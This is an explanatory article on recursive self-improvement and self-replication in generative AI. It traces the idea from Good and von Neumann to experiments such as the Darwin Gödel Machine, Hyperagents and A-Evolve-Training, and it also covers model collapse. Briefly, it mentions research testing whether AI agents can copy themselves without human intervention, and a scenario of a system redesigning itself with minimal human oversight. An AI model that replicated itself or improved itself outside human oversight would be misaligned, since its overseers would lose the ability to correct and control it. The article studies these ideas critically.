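# Recursive self-improvement and self-replication in generative AI as a route to a superintelligent society

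## The argument and where it came from

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which AI systems make better AI systems, which are then better at making the next ones. Self-replication is a process in which a system makes a working copy of itself that can also make copies. Some writers combine the two and conclude that generative AI (systems trained on large bodies of data to produce new text, code, images or other output) could lead to a lasting society of machines far more intelligent than people. Both ideas are older than generative AI. The mathematician John von Neumann lectured on machines that build machines in 1949, and the statistician I. J. Good published the standard statement of runaway self-improvement in 1965. The new element in the 2020s was machines that write software, including the software of AI systems.

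### From training text to agent

Most of the generative systems discussed here are large language models. A language model is a neural network, a long calculation whose result depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Developers start with random weights and an enormous body of text, including computer code. A program cuts the text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and feeds a stretch of them to the network, which assigns a probability to every possible next token. If p is the probability the network gave to the token that came next in the text, training adjusts the weights to reduce the average of −log p. After trillions of these predictions, the network can continue almost any kind of text.

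A model trained only to continue text may not do what someone asks, so developers train it further using rewards. The model produces several answers to a task, something scores them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. The scores can come from people, from a second model that predicts people's preferences, or from an automatic check such as a test suite for a program. Anything that checks outputs in this way is called a verifier. When a verifier is reliable and easy to run, training can proceed with very little human help.

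The finished model is a file of weights. In ordinary use the weights stay fixed, so running the model does not improve it. Copying the file copies the model exactly, but the copy does nothing until someone loads it onto chips with enough memory.

A model alone only produces text. It becomes an agent when developers connect it to tools through a control program, often called scaffolding. The control program gives the model a goal and a list of available tools. The model writes a command, for example to open a file or run a script. The control program executes the command, adds the result to the text, and prompts the model for the next step. This repeats until the task ends. An agent can therefore improve through changes to its control program, its weights, the data and code that produced the weights, or the chips it runs on. An agent can edit a control program in minutes, while training new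 weights for a leading model can take months and a new generation of chips takes years.

### Good's ultraintelligent machine

Good (1965) opened *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* by claiming that humanity's survival depends on building such a machine early. Good defined it as a machine that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines would also meet the definition, so they could design still better ones. Good concluded that this would "unquestionably" lead to an "intelligence explosion" that leaves human intelligence far behind.

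The argument depends heavily on the definition of an ultraintelligent machine. If a machine is better than every engineer at engineering, it is hard to deny that it could design a machine that is better still. But the definition does not settle how much better each successor would be or how long each round would take, and both affect whether the process would count as an "explosion". On the size of the improvement, Good guessed that if people could build a machine of ordinary human ability, doubling the cost would probably make it ultraintelligent.

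Good was more open about the gap in an earlier essay, *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962). He explained that by "explosive" he meant progress far faster than any science had yet seen, and he asked whether machine intelligence might have a ceiling. He bet that it does not, but thought that if it does, the main hope of explosive progress would lie in specially bred human geniuses.

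Good wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. That condition is easy to leave out. *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (Yampolskiy, 2015), for example, quotes the sentence without it.

As a forecaster Good did unevenly. In 1962 he guessed 1978, and in 1965 he thought it more probable than not that the machine would arrive within the twentieth century. On design he did better. He expected a very large artificial neural net, taught partly by positive and negative reinforcement and highly capable with language. (He also thought miniature radio transmitters might link the artificial neurons.)

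The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge popularised the name "singularity" for the event, meaning the point past which existing models of the world stop working. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. He thought Good had described the runaway process but had not pursued its most disturbing consequence, that such a machine would not be anyone's tool. He also allowed for other routes, including computer networks that "wake up" together with their users. Vinge was less dogmatic than his reputation suggests. His *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography* lists a 2007 talk called "What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen?"

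Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist, changed the argument's starting point to a "seed AI", a program that need not be highly intelligent at first so long as it can understand and rework its own design. The idea is related to Alan Turing's 1950 proposal that programmers imitate a child's mind and then educate it. Yudkowsky did not expect self-improvement to go well by default. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, by Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, restated Good's argument as the reason for an institute devoted to preventing a catastrophe.

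The inventor Ray Kurzweil relied on trend lines. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (Everitt, Lea and Hutter, 2018) reports that in 2005 he estimated artificial general intelligence (AGI) would arrive in about 2029. AGI means a system that equals or exceeds human intelligence across a wide variety of cognitive tasks. Yudkowsky objected that people use the word "singularity" for both Kurzweil's smooth curve and Good's sudden upswing, which are incompatible predictions.

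Good compared his machine with any one person. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) set a higher standard, writing of systems whose capabilities far surpass those of biological humanity as a whole. Much of the subject's present vocabulary comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, including a classification of the forms superintelligence might take.

### Von Neumann's machines that build machines

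The replication half of the argument began with two seemingly obvious but contradictory ideas that von Neumann described in a lecture at Illinois in December 1949. One is that a machine that builds another must contain a full description of it, plus rules for assembling it, so the machine should be more complicated than its product, and each generation should be simpler than the last. The other is that living organisms descend from far simpler ancestors.

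He resolved the conflict by proposing a critical size below which machines can build only simpler machines. Above it, with the right arrangement, each machine can build others more complex and capable than itself, and the process can become "explosive". He guessed that the threshold is in the millions of parts if the parts are simple, and warned that all of this would stay vague until someone defined "complication" properly.

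Von Neumann and Good thus used the same word for different processes. Good meant machines that deliberately design better machines. Von Neumann was interested in reproduction with inheritable changes, and *From Idea to Reality*, a history of self-reproducing machines, stresses that he wanted it as a way to produce a lineage of machines that could grow complex enough to solve hard scientific and engineering problems. In his design, a machine builds whatever a coded tape describes and then copies the tape. The design assumes a practically unlimited supply of free-floating parts and includes no source of fuel or means of repair.

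### What generative AI added

In 2015, Yampolskiy described recursively self-improving software as a purely theoretical concept with no working example. At the time, no general-purpose program could write useful programs. Language models now can, which matters to the argument because an AI system's control program and training code are text that a model can edit.

The Darwin Gödel Machine of 2025 is a direct attempt at recursive self-improvement. Its agents propose changes to their own code and test the results, and the system archives the successful variants as starting points for further changes. *Hyperagents* (2026) points out that this design is limited because the step that generates instructions for improvement was fixed by hand, and introduces agents that can rewrite that step too. If agents can improve the improvement mechanism itself, progress could "in principle" speed itself up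 and be "potentially unbounded". The Darwin Gödel Machine's demonstrated result, however, concerns coding.

Researchers have also discussed the other parts of the argument. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, mentions AI systems that found faster ways to multiply matrices and improved circuits in production chips. *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025) describes tests of whether agents built on models from eight families could copy themselves, an ability the leading AI companies list in their threat models.

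Generative AI also broadened the view of what could do the improving and what could be improved. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that Good's idea does not require a single program to rewrite its own code. AI agents, human researchers, automated evaluators and computers can together form the feedback loop, provided that the gains from one cycle add to the capacity for the next. AI assistance with research does not by itself show that such a cycle exists.

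### The six premises

In its current form the argument comes to this:

1. Generative systems can improve themselves.
2. The gains compound without a near ceiling.
3. The systems can copy themselves and keep the copies running.
4. They can redesign and build their own hardware.
5. The result is a superintelligent society, meaning a lasting population of AI systems that divide labour, coordinate and reproduce, and that together greatly exceed human performance in virtually all domains of interest.
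6. That outcome is desirable.

Few writers assert all six premises. Good's argument depends on only the first two, and he said he was unsure about the sixth. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes a hypothetical single system that redesigns its own architecture, improves its own training, designs better hardware and looks for new methods of improvement with minimal human oversight. This scenario, which the paper presents as a danger, covers premises 1, 2 and the design half of 4.

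Self-improvement requires a standard to measure it against. In the Harvard Gazette's *Who knew self-improvement could be so terrifying?*, Jonathan Zittrain, a Harvard professor of law and computer science, describes people asking an AI to create a better AI, by analogy its child, then asking the child to create its own child, and so on. He asks how anyone knows what counts as "better". If each generation may also revise the definition, later generations could differ greatly from the first, and Zittrain takes this as one sign of how hard it is to get the process going at all.

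"Keep running" is a stronger requirement than "copy", because a running copy needs computers, electricity and somebody or something to pay for them. "Build" is likewise a stronger requirement than "redesign", because a chip design is just a file, while building the chip requires a factory.

### Which premises depend on which

Recursive self-improvement does not require self-replication. A laboratory could use one system to help train a single successor, then switch the original off. In his 1962 essay, Good wanted the world to end up with a single machine, controlled by the United Nations.

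Replication can also occur without improvement. Computer viruses have copied themselves for decades without becoming more intelligent. Even copying with inherited changes may produce little improvement. *From Idea to Reality* describes early experiments by the mathematician Nils Aall Barricelli, in which whole numbers on a strip of squares copied themselves into nearby squares and mutated when two of them collided. The population adapted and stabilized, but Barricelli saw that the numbers would never become more than plain numbers, however many mutations occurred. More complex structures appeared only after he changed the rules so that numbers could reproduce only with the help of others.

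Premise 1 (self-improvement) can also be true while premise 2 (compounding without a near ceiling) is false. If the first round yields a gain of g and each later round yields half the gain of the one before, the total, g + g/2 + g/4 + …, never exceeds 2g. Yampolskiy gives the example of a program that speeds up other programs and that someone applies to its own source code. It might become 20% faster on the first pass and 3% faster on the second, then stop improving after a few more.

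The hardware premise is somewhat separate from the rest of the argument. Better software could help produce still better software on existing chips, and people could manufacture chips that an AI designed. But if software gains ran out, further compounding would depend on better hardware, and a machine society meant to outlast human support would have to build and maintain its own hardware.

Premises 1 to 4 do not quite establish the society of premise 5, because a large number of very capable copies would still have to coordinate. Good assumed this would be easy, with machines communicating so closely that whether they were one machine or several would be a matter of definition. The society could also arise without self-improvement. Genewein and colleagues describe four routes from AGI to superintelligence: more computing power, new kinds of AI, large collectives of agents, and recursive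 improvement. Refuting recursive improvement would not rule out the other three.

Premise 6 does not follow from the first five, because it is a value judgement and they are claims about what machines can do and what would result. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis gives another reason not to infer it from them. As Everitt and colleagues summarise it, the thesis holds that essentially any level of intelligence is compatible with any type of goal, so a highly intelligent system might devote itself to computing the digits of π and see nothing wrong with that. Someone who rejects the thesis would still have to say for whom the society is good. I. J. Good estimated that the economist J. M. Keynes was worth at least £100,000 million to the world and suggested a value of a "megakeynes" for the ultraintelligent machine, but he added that "the sign is uncertain", meaning that its value could be negative.

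### Proponents and doubters

Besides Good, Vinge, Kurzweil, Yudkowsky and Bostrom, the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky predicted in 1966 that programs with a genuine capacity for self-improvement would set off a rapid evolutionary process. The philosopher David Chalmers turned Good's reasoning into a proof by induction, which assumes that each increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design successors. The physicist Max Tegmark described "Life 3.0", a stage of life that designs both its software (its mind) and its hardware (its body). Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said in July 2026 that the singularity was already under way. Genewein and colleagues make the milder claim that nobody can rule out continued acceleration.

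Skeptics reject different premises of the argument. The computer scientist Toby Walsh argues that an intelligence explosion is far from inevitable, partly because a dog that thinks faster will still never beat a decent human at chess. The philosopher David Thorstad questions whether growth could keep accelerating for as long as the argument requires. Theodore Modis, a critic of Kurzweil, argues that a curve that levels off fits the historical data better than one that keeps climbing. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to be a "normal technology", with effects on the scale of the internet, and expect societies to have time to adapt. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) compares self-sustaining improvement with the attempt to make life from non-living chemicals, where researchers have produced many of the components but still find it very hard to build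 a living system from them.

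## What counts as recursive self-improvement

People apply the term "recursive self-improvement" both to a chatbot that corrects a paragraph it wrote and to a machine that designs its own successor. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (Conitzer, 2026) uses it in the second sense, with each successor designing a better one.

A "better" system can be one that is better at its tasks, such as fixing bugs or playing chess, or one that is better at making improved AI systems. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) attributes the second, stricter meaning to Yudkowsky, who required self-improvement to expand the system's capacity to improve, not just raise its task score.

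In symbols, let P(S) be the score of system S on its tasks. Let Q(S) be how far S can raise the score of some standard starting system within a fixed budget of time and computing. If S makes a successor S′ with P(S′) > P(S), it has made an improvement. The process is recursive if Q(S′) > Q(S) as well and S′ carries out the next round. A chess program that trains itself to play better raises P and leaves Q alone, because playing chess well doesn't help with writing training code. A coding agent that becomes better at coding may raise both, since its control program is itself code. (Even a rising Q does not guarantee acceleration, because each improvement may be harder to find than the last.)

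CNA's *Chinese researchers map out five-stage plan for AI to improve* also requires that an improvement persist beyond one task and that successor systems inherit it, which excludes a chatbot correcting a single response. Bai, Bai and colleagues (2026) write in *Compile Once, Run Cheap* that a higher final score does not prove that a process improved itself. If an agent makes ten attempts and someone keeps the best, the score goes up even though the agent has learned nothing.

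### Five processes with one name

| Process | What changes | Who sets the goal | Who or what checks the result | Does the improver get better? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A model revises an answer | One piece of text | The user | The model, or an outside test | No |
| A model trains on its own output | The weights | Developers | A verifier that developers chose | The model may; the training method usually does not |
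| An agent rewrites its control program | The code around fixed weights | Developers | Usually a benchmark | Sometimes |
| AI systems do part of the research behind the next model | Training code and data, then the weights | Mostly people | Automatic tests and people | Yes, if the next model is better at research |
| AI systems do all of that research | Potentially everything that produces the next model | AI systems, perhaps under one broad human instruction | AI systems and automatic tests | Yes, on the same condition |

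Revising an answer is the weakest of these. The model writes a draft, criticises it and writes another, but the model itself doesn't change. Even the revised answer may be no better. Bai and colleagues cite two audits of self-revision. One found that models repair their own code usefully only when running the code gives strong feedback, and the other found that models do not improve their own reasoning without outside feedback.

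Training a model on its own output changes the model, but developers still choose the tasks, the verifier and the learning algorithm. *Hyperagents* gives the example of neural networks that became superhuman at Go and chess by playing themselves, while the human-designed learning algorithm stayed fixed. Repeatedly training models on the output of earlier ones can also cause model collapse, a loss of quality and diversity.

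When an agent rewrites its control program, it can change its tools, memory, instructions and order of steps. The model's weights stay fixed, so the agent can make better use of the model's abilities but cannot add to them. Researchers have studied this form of recursive self-improvement most directly, because each round takes little time and they can inspect the code.

AI systems already do part of the research behind new models. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* states that its model Claude can match or outperform skilled people at running a well-specified experiment, but that large gaps remain in choosing goals. Anthropic illustrates the difference with an engineer's career, which starts with fixing a broken export button, moves on to investigating why a network slows down under heavy load, and eventually involves deciding what the team should build next quarter. Yang, an interviewee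 quoted in Der Spiegel (2026), does not yet call this genuine recursive self-improvement, because people still decide which part of the code the AI should improve and developers must check the code line by line, since too much of it doesn't work.

Complete automation would remove people from both jobs. In Yang's version, the system would need a single instruction, to develop a superintelligence, which it would then break down into smaller tasks. Complete automation would not guarantee recursion, because AI systems could run every step of model development and still produce successors that are no better at AI research than they are, in which case Q would never rise.

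### The Gödel machine

The strictest design for a self-improving program dates from 2003. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber named it after the logician Kurt Gödel, whose work showed how a formal system can make statements about itself. A Gödel machine may rewrite any part of its own code, but only after it proves that the rewrite is beneficial. It works like this:

1. The machine starts with a program for acting in the world and a utility function, which assigns a number to how well things go over its lifetime. It also has a list of axioms that describe its hardware, its own code and what its designers know about the environment.
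2. While the first program acts, a second one searches systematically through possible proofs.
3. The search looks for one kind of theorem. For a candidate rewrite c, the theorem is U(switch to c now) > U(keep the present code and go on searching), where U is expected utility.
4. If the search finds such a proof, the machine switches to c. Otherwise it changes nothing.

The right-hand side of the inequality represents the value of continuing to search, so the machine does not make a rewrite that would bring a small gain today but prevent a larger one tomorrow. A rewrite can also replace the proof searcher, so no part of the improver is protected. In theory, the Gödel machine fully satisfies the strict definition, with people setting the goal at the start and a proof checker evaluating each change.

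The problem is step 3, because nobody has the axioms needed to prove that, say, a reworded instruction will make a language model fix more bugs. Even with such axioms, Gödel's incompleteness theorem implies that some beneficial rewrites may have no proof in the machine's formal system, and the machine would skip them. *Hyperagents* describes approaches that rely on such proofs as impractical in real-world settings.

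### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The Darwin Gödel Machine, a system whose agents edit their own code, replaces the proof with a test. Its archive starts with one coding agent, built around a language model whose weights stay fixed. In each round, the system picks a parent from the archive, and a fixed procedure reads the parent's code and past results and writes an instruction about what to change. The parent follows this instruction to edit a copy of itself. The system then tests the copy on a set of programming tasks and adds the copy to the archive if it works. Keeping many variants matters because an agent with a mediocre score may have a descendant with a very good one.

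*Beyond Superintelligence* gives the main result as a rise from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench, a benchmark of software repair tasks. *Hyperagents* reports the results on a second coding benchmark, Polyglot, where the score rose over 80 rounds from 14.0% to 38.0% on the tasks that guided the search, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full benchmark. Because the gain was 24 points on the search tasks but only 16.5 on the full benchmark, part of the larger gain was probably specific to the search tasks.

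It is harder to tell whether the system got better at improving itself. It may have, because editing an agent's code is a coding task, so an agent that codes better should also be better at editing itself. *Hyperagents* notes that this reasoning fails for other skills, since an agent that learned to write better poetry would be no better at modifying its own code. The procedure that writes the instructions also never changes.

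The Darwin Gödel Machine's researchers also tested it on tasks outside coding. One task was to predict whether a conference had accepted a research paper. Another was to write reward functions, the scoring rules that a simulated four-legged robot uses to learn to move. The unmodified system had a median test score of zero on both. It scored 0.590 and 0.348, respectively, only after people rewrote the instruction step for each task.

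### Hyperagents

The Hyperagents system, first released in March 2026, makes the instruction step editable. Each hyperagent is a single program containing a task agent, which attempts the task, and a meta agent, which modifies programs. The meta agent can edit the whole program, including itself. It starts out very simple, with tools for running commands and editing files, the results of earlier agents and a count of the remaining rounds. The archive works much as before, and the system favours parents that score well and have few working offspring.

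The researchers ran each method five times, for 100 rounds on the two non-coding tasks. These are the median scores on test tasks that played no part in the search:

| System | Predicting paper decisions | Robot reward design |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0.000 | 0.060 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, unmodified | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine with a hand-written instruction step for each task | 0.590 | 0.348 |
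| Hyperagents | 0.710 | 0.372 |
| Hyperagents with the meta agent frozen | 0.000 | 0.213 |
| Hyperagents without an archive | 0.000 | 0.116 |

The most useful comparison is with the frozen version, which still produced and tested new task agents but whose meta agent could not change. It made much less progress, so the gains came partly from the system getting better at making improvements, which is what the strict definition requires.

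The starting scores of zero, however, can make the gains look larger than they are. The starting agent scored zero at predicting paper decisions because it gave its answers in the wrong format. Since the only choices are "accept" and "reject", an agent that fixes the format and learns little else will score well above zero. Hyperagents needed no customisation, but it did not beat the hand-customised Darwin Gödel Machine by a statistically significant margin. In coding, the Darwin Gödel Machine's original domain, Hyperagents did about as well, rising from 8.4% to 26.7% on the full Polyglot benchmark.

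A second experiment came close to measuring Q directly. The researchers froze a meta agent and let it produce up to 50 new task agents for an unfamiliar job, grading solutions to Olympiad-level mathematics problems. Their measure, improvement@50, is the test score of the best new agent minus that of the starting agent. It was 0.0 for the original meta agent and 0.630 for hyperagents from the earlier runs on paper decisions and robots. When the researchers transferred the two parts of the hyperagents separately, the evolved meta agent, which does the improving, achieved 0.620 and the evolved task agent achieved 0.100, so nearly all of the benefit came from the meta agent.

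The meta agents had mostly acquired the habits of an organised engineer. One wrote a program to record scores across generations and calculate whether they were rising. Another kept notes on which versions had done best, which changes had overcorrected, and what to combine next.

The advantage shrank over a longer run. After 200 rounds, with the meta agent now free to change, the transferred hyperagents reached 0.640 and those that began from scratch reached 0.610, but the difference was not statistically significant. Transfer helped early on, but there is little sign that it raised the level the system could eventually reach. The gain was also much smaller when the system started from a grader that already worked, raising its accuracy on the complete grading benchmark from 56.1% to 60.1%. That gain is a better guide to what the method adds to a competent system than a rise from zero.

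The language model, the set of tasks and the scoring stayed fixed throughout, as did the rule for choosing parents in the main experiments. *Hyperagents* states that its results do not establish unbounded or self-accelerating improvement. They do show Q rising in a small, enclosed setting, and few other experiments have measured Q.

### A scale with five levels

*The Last AI Built by Humans*, a preprint by Duan and colleagues from September 2026, sorts systems by how much of the improving they take over from people. Its contributors work at ByteDance, Tsinghua University and the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, among other places. As CNA and Bai and colleagues describe the scale, it runs roughly as follows:

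1. The system carries out improvement procedures that engineers designed.
2. It chooses how to improve itself.
3. It decides what new information or experience it needs.
4. It adapts to changes after deployment.
5. It lastingly refines the methods by which AI improves.

The preprint gives no timetable. It expects progress through the levels to differ by field, with a fairly clear path in software engineering and greater obstacles in robotics and scientific discovery. Its authors also say, according to Live Science's *Could AI ever build itself?*, that building successors becomes pointless if developing and testing each one costs more than it is worth. Kayla Blomquist, an AI researcher at Oxford, told Live Science that the preprint describes a gradual handover of responsibility, so there may never be an obvious "last" model built by humans.

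The scale is useful for asking who decides what, but a system can reach a high level without meeting the requirements of the lower ones. Hyperagents, for example, rewrites its own method of improvement, which is the mark of level 5, but it does so in a sandbox on tasks that people chose, and it has no deployment to adapt to.

Level 5 also needs a firm boundary, since almost any change can pass for a change of method. *Who Improves the Robot?* (2026) draws it at the "meta-level update", which changes the improvement procedure itself, such as its objective, update rule or criterion for selecting candidates, and keeps the change for later rounds. A system that writes a new reward function because its procedure calls for one is only running the procedure. Li, Li and Li (2026), in *From 0-to-1 to 1-to-N*, propose a related checklist for public systems: a target that others can inspect, something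 that modifies it at the meta level, selection guided by feedback, and continuation into further rounds. Neither test requires the system to work without people, which raises the question of what the "self" is.

### What is the "self"?

An AI company's development process includes engineers, data centres, benchmarks and human judges as well as language models. In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, the artist and writer Eryk Salvaggio (2026) argues that something in a loop has to generate a signal about what is good and something has to change that signal, and that a model currently cannot do this equally well across all the layers of its own architecture. He compares a fully closed loop to a microphone in front of its own loudspeaker, because agents with the same training will converge on the same ideas and the loop will amplify noise.

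Salvaggio's evidence includes an experiment in which agents received research questions from papers that human researchers had submitted to a machine-learning conference but not yet published. The agents handled the engineering but, according to the human researchers who graded them, failed at choosing hypotheses, using feedback and recognising when to abandon an approach. Salvaggio infers that success at automatically marked tasks does not show that an agent can decide which tasks are worth doing, which is a fair conclusion about current agents.

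Peter Bentley, a professor of digital biology at University College London, told Live Science that a system cannot recursively self-improve unless it can also enhance its own training and hardware and test itself exhaustively in real-world settings. He calls the idea that AI will start generating better and better AIs by itself "nonsense".

But *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* argues that a loop does not need to fit inside one program so long as each cycle's gains feed the next. This seems right, because scientists who use their instruments to build better ones are in such a loop even though they buy electricity from a power company. Bentley's conditions are reasonable limits on how far a software loop could go alone, but they are too strict as a definition.

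This reply makes the term too broad to be informative about AI, though. If the "self" can include everyone at the company, then every improvement an engineer thinks of is self-improvement, and the computer industry has been improving itself recursively since engineers first used computers to design computers.

*MetaRSI / RSI2* (2026) suggests reporting two numbers with each result, one for what the loop amplified and one for what it imported from outside. For example, the Darwin Gödel Machine scored 0.590 on paper decisions with a hand-written instruction step, but the median score without that step was zero. The step was imported, so the 0.590 can't be credited to self-improvement alone.

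As with the frozen meta agent, a practical way to do this accounting is to freeze one part of the loop, let the others continue, and measure how much of the gain disappears. In principle, a company could do the same by keeping the same staff and chips but having everyone use last year's model. If progress slowed sharply, then however one defines the "self", the current model would be contributing a great deal to building its successor.

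### Three hard cases

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve uses language models to propose edits to a program, scores the results with an automatic evaluator, and bases further edits on the good versions. *A-Evolve-Training* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2026) lists scheduling methods, mathematical procedures and hardware-level code among the things AlphaEvolve has searched for. *Beyond Superintelligence* reports that algorithms from AlphaEvolve go back into Gemini, Google's family of language models. AlphaEvolve runs on Gemini, so it contributes to the models that propose its edits.

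AlphaEvolve does part of the research behind the next model, while people choose which algorithms to improve and write the evaluators. This forms a loop, because better algorithms can make it cheaper to train a better Gemini, which can then propose better edits. But a cheaper training run doesn't show that the next AlphaEvolve is better at finding new solutions. To show that, someone would have to give the old and new models the same unsolved problems and the same budget, and compare what they found. Until then, AlphaEvolve can fairly be called a contributor to a recursive process whose strength is unknown.

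**A-Evolve-Training.** Shi and colleagues, at Amazon, built a system that carries out post-training, the further training that follows a model's initial training on text. It worked on a 30-billion-parameter Nemotron model from the chip company NVIDIA and competed on the public leaderboard of a reasoning challenge. (Live Science uses this experiment as its example of limited recursive self-improvement, next to the five-level scale.)

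People first prepared a working baseline with the model, the data pipeline, and the training and evaluation code. In each round, eight identical agents received fresh copies of this baseline. One ran it to measure random variation, and the other seven tried different changes, such as a new data mixture or training schedule. They launched the training runs, fixed failures and wrote up the results. Another agent combined the reports with the leaderboard scores. A meta agent then rewrote the search policy for the next round, under rules that it could read but not change.

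| Round | Internal score | Leaderboard score |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| 2 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| 3 | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| 4 | 0.89 | 0.86 |

The best human entry scored 0.87, and the system ranked eighth out of about 4,000. The work took several weeks on clusters of NVIDIA H200 chips, with no human intervention after the baseline was prepared.

In round 3, the agents raised the internal score to a record, largely by training the model on equation puzzles, its apparent weak spot. The leaderboard score hardly moved. For round 4, the meta agent stopped asking for higher internal scores and asked for changes that would raise the leaderboard score, even if they lowered the internal one. Shi and colleagues consider this a discovery, because the system changed what it counted as evidence.

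That is somewhat generous, because the human-written rules already made the leaderboard authoritative and told the meta agent to watch the gap between the two scores. The leaderboard also guided the search, so the final score of 0.86 is not an independent check. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that the finding rests on one unreplicated campaign, one base model and one benchmark. They later ran the system on models with 120 billion and 550 billion parameters. Those later runs showed that the loop can run at that size, but not that its results are competitive.

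A-Evolve-Training belongs with AI systems that do part of the research, though it does a large part. Its search policy improved from round to round, which is a modest change to the improvement process itself. But the newly trained model never replaced the agents that trained it, so its higher score could not improve the next round. People made the largest improvement to that process. Their first design gave agents specialised roles, like those in a human research team. When it failed, they replaced it with identical agents that carry no memory between rounds.

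**Robot skills written by a frozen model.** Bai and colleagues call their method "Skill-RSI", where RSI stands for recursive self-improvement. A coding agent writes a program for a simulated two-armed robot, runs it, reads the record of what went wrong and writes the next version. When a version is good enough, the system freezes it, then draws new layouts to test it on. The finished skills run without the model that wrote them. Each cost $4.29 to $8.22 to write, or about $55 including failed campaigns.

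The versions form a lineage, since version 5 descends from version 4. In all eight controlled comparisons, repairing an earlier version produced a better skill than rewriting it from scratch. Repair beat the best of several independent attempts in only five of eight comparisons, so some of its advantage comes from making more attempts. Five of the seven finished skills had met their targets in the first draft and needed no repair.

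Bai and colleagues place the method at the first three of Duan's five levels and do not claim the fifth. They write that the recursion is over the artifact and not the author. The model's weights, instructions, tools and method of diagnosis stay the same throughout the run, so P rises for the skill while Q for its author does not change. This makes the method closer to revising an answer than to recursive self-improvement in the strict sense, although the product lasts and other systems can use it.

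## Whether a model can improve by learning from its own output

In the robot experiment, the model that wrote the skills stayed fixed. Training a model on its own output does change the model, but one objection applies particularly to generative AI. Everything a model writes comes from its weights, its instructions and some random numbers, so it is hard to see how training on that writing could teach it anything new.

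Information theory makes the objection precise. Let W be a fact about the world, D the training data, M the trained model and X its output. If M depends on W only through D, and X depends on W only through M, then

I(W; X) ≤ I(W; M) ≤ I(W; D),

where I(W; X) is the amount by which knowing X reduces uncertainty about W. This is the data-processing inequality. A model that has never read anything about a particular village can write a thousand pages about it, and the pages will still carry no information about how many people live there.

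The inequality limits how much information the output can carry, but not how well a model uses the information it has. The rules of chess determine the best move in every position, yet most people who know the rules play badly. A model could therefore become much more capable without learning any new facts, if it received feedback on which of its outputs were good.

### Model collapse

If nothing sorts the good outputs from the bad, repeatedly training a model on its own output makes it worse. A simple generative model shows why. Suppose adult heights in some country follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a mean of 170 cm and a variance of 100 cm² (a standard deviation of 10 cm). The model consists of two numbers, a mean and a variance. To train the first model, someone measures ten people and calculates the mean and variance of the sample. To train the second, they draw ten random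 heights from the first model and repeat the calculation, and so on.

A sample of ten heights usually misses the very tall and the very short, and its values lie closer to their own average than to the true one. The variance fitted to a sample of n values is on average (n − 1)/n times the variance of the distribution they came from. Starting from a variance of 100, the average after t generations is 100 × (1 − 1/n)^t, which halves about every seven generations when n = 10 and about every 700 when n = 1,000. The mean also drifts, because each sample's average is slightly off and later generations don't correct the error. Eventually the model generates almost identical heights, which could be anywhere in the original range.

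(Dividing by n − 1 instead of n would keep the average variance at 100, but only because a few runs end up with enormous variances. In a typical run it still shrinks towards zero.)

Adding real measurements changes the outcome. This table gives the average variance when every model after the first trains on ten values, some of them new measurements of real people:

| Generation | No real values | One real value in ten | Five real values in ten |
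|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| 5 | 59 | 71 | 88 |
| 10 | 35 | 66 | 88 |
| 20 | 12 | 64 | 88 |
| 50 | 0.5 | 64 | 88 |

In a language model, rare facts and unusual phrasings are the equivalents of very tall people. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that each generation samples them less often, until the model becomes repetitive. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (Xie and Hu, 2026) shows that in a loop with no real data, all the probability ends up on a single outcome in the limit. Each outcome's chance of being the one that remains equals its probability at the start. Developers can accidentally speed this up, since common settings for generating text favour likely words and remove rare ones before the next model trains.

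The best-known experiments on training models on model output date from 2023 and 2024. According to *Context Collapse* (2026), Shumailov and colleagues found that doing this indiscriminately causes irreversible defects, with rare events disappearing and the model's behaviour narrowing. Alemohammad and colleagues named the process "Model Autophagy Disorder", or MAD, by analogy with mad cow disease. These results led some people to expect that generative AI would degrade its own training data as machine-written text filled the internet.

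Later work suggests that collapse is largely avoidable. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) proves that collapse is inevitable for repeatedly refitted normal distributions if each generation's synthetic data replace the real data. Larger samples do not prevent this, but retaining even 1% real data qualitatively changes the result. Xie and Hu report several studies in which accumulating real data, rather than replacing them, reduced collapse.

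This seems to conflict with a theoretical result by Dohmatob and colleagues, who showed that as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from generalising better. Much of the conflict comes from different uses of the word "collapse". It can mean that a model decays until it is useless, but *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) defines it as a model doing significantly worse than it would have with the same amount of natural data. A model can collapse in this second sense because it stops improving, without decaying.

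Stopping the decay does not by itself produce improvement. In the table, no column rises above 90, the figure for ten real measurements. Improvement requires new information, and *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* (2026) describes one way to add it. The method starts from verified data, such as human data, and generates a large bank of new questions aimed at the current model's weaknesses. It then selects a small batch, has a "strong verified labeler" supply the answers, and adds the batch to everything collected so far. Each new model is trained from the same base model, so errors in one model's weights do not carry over directly to the next. The model does not learn only from its own output, because the labeler's answers provide information it lacks.

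### What a verifier adds

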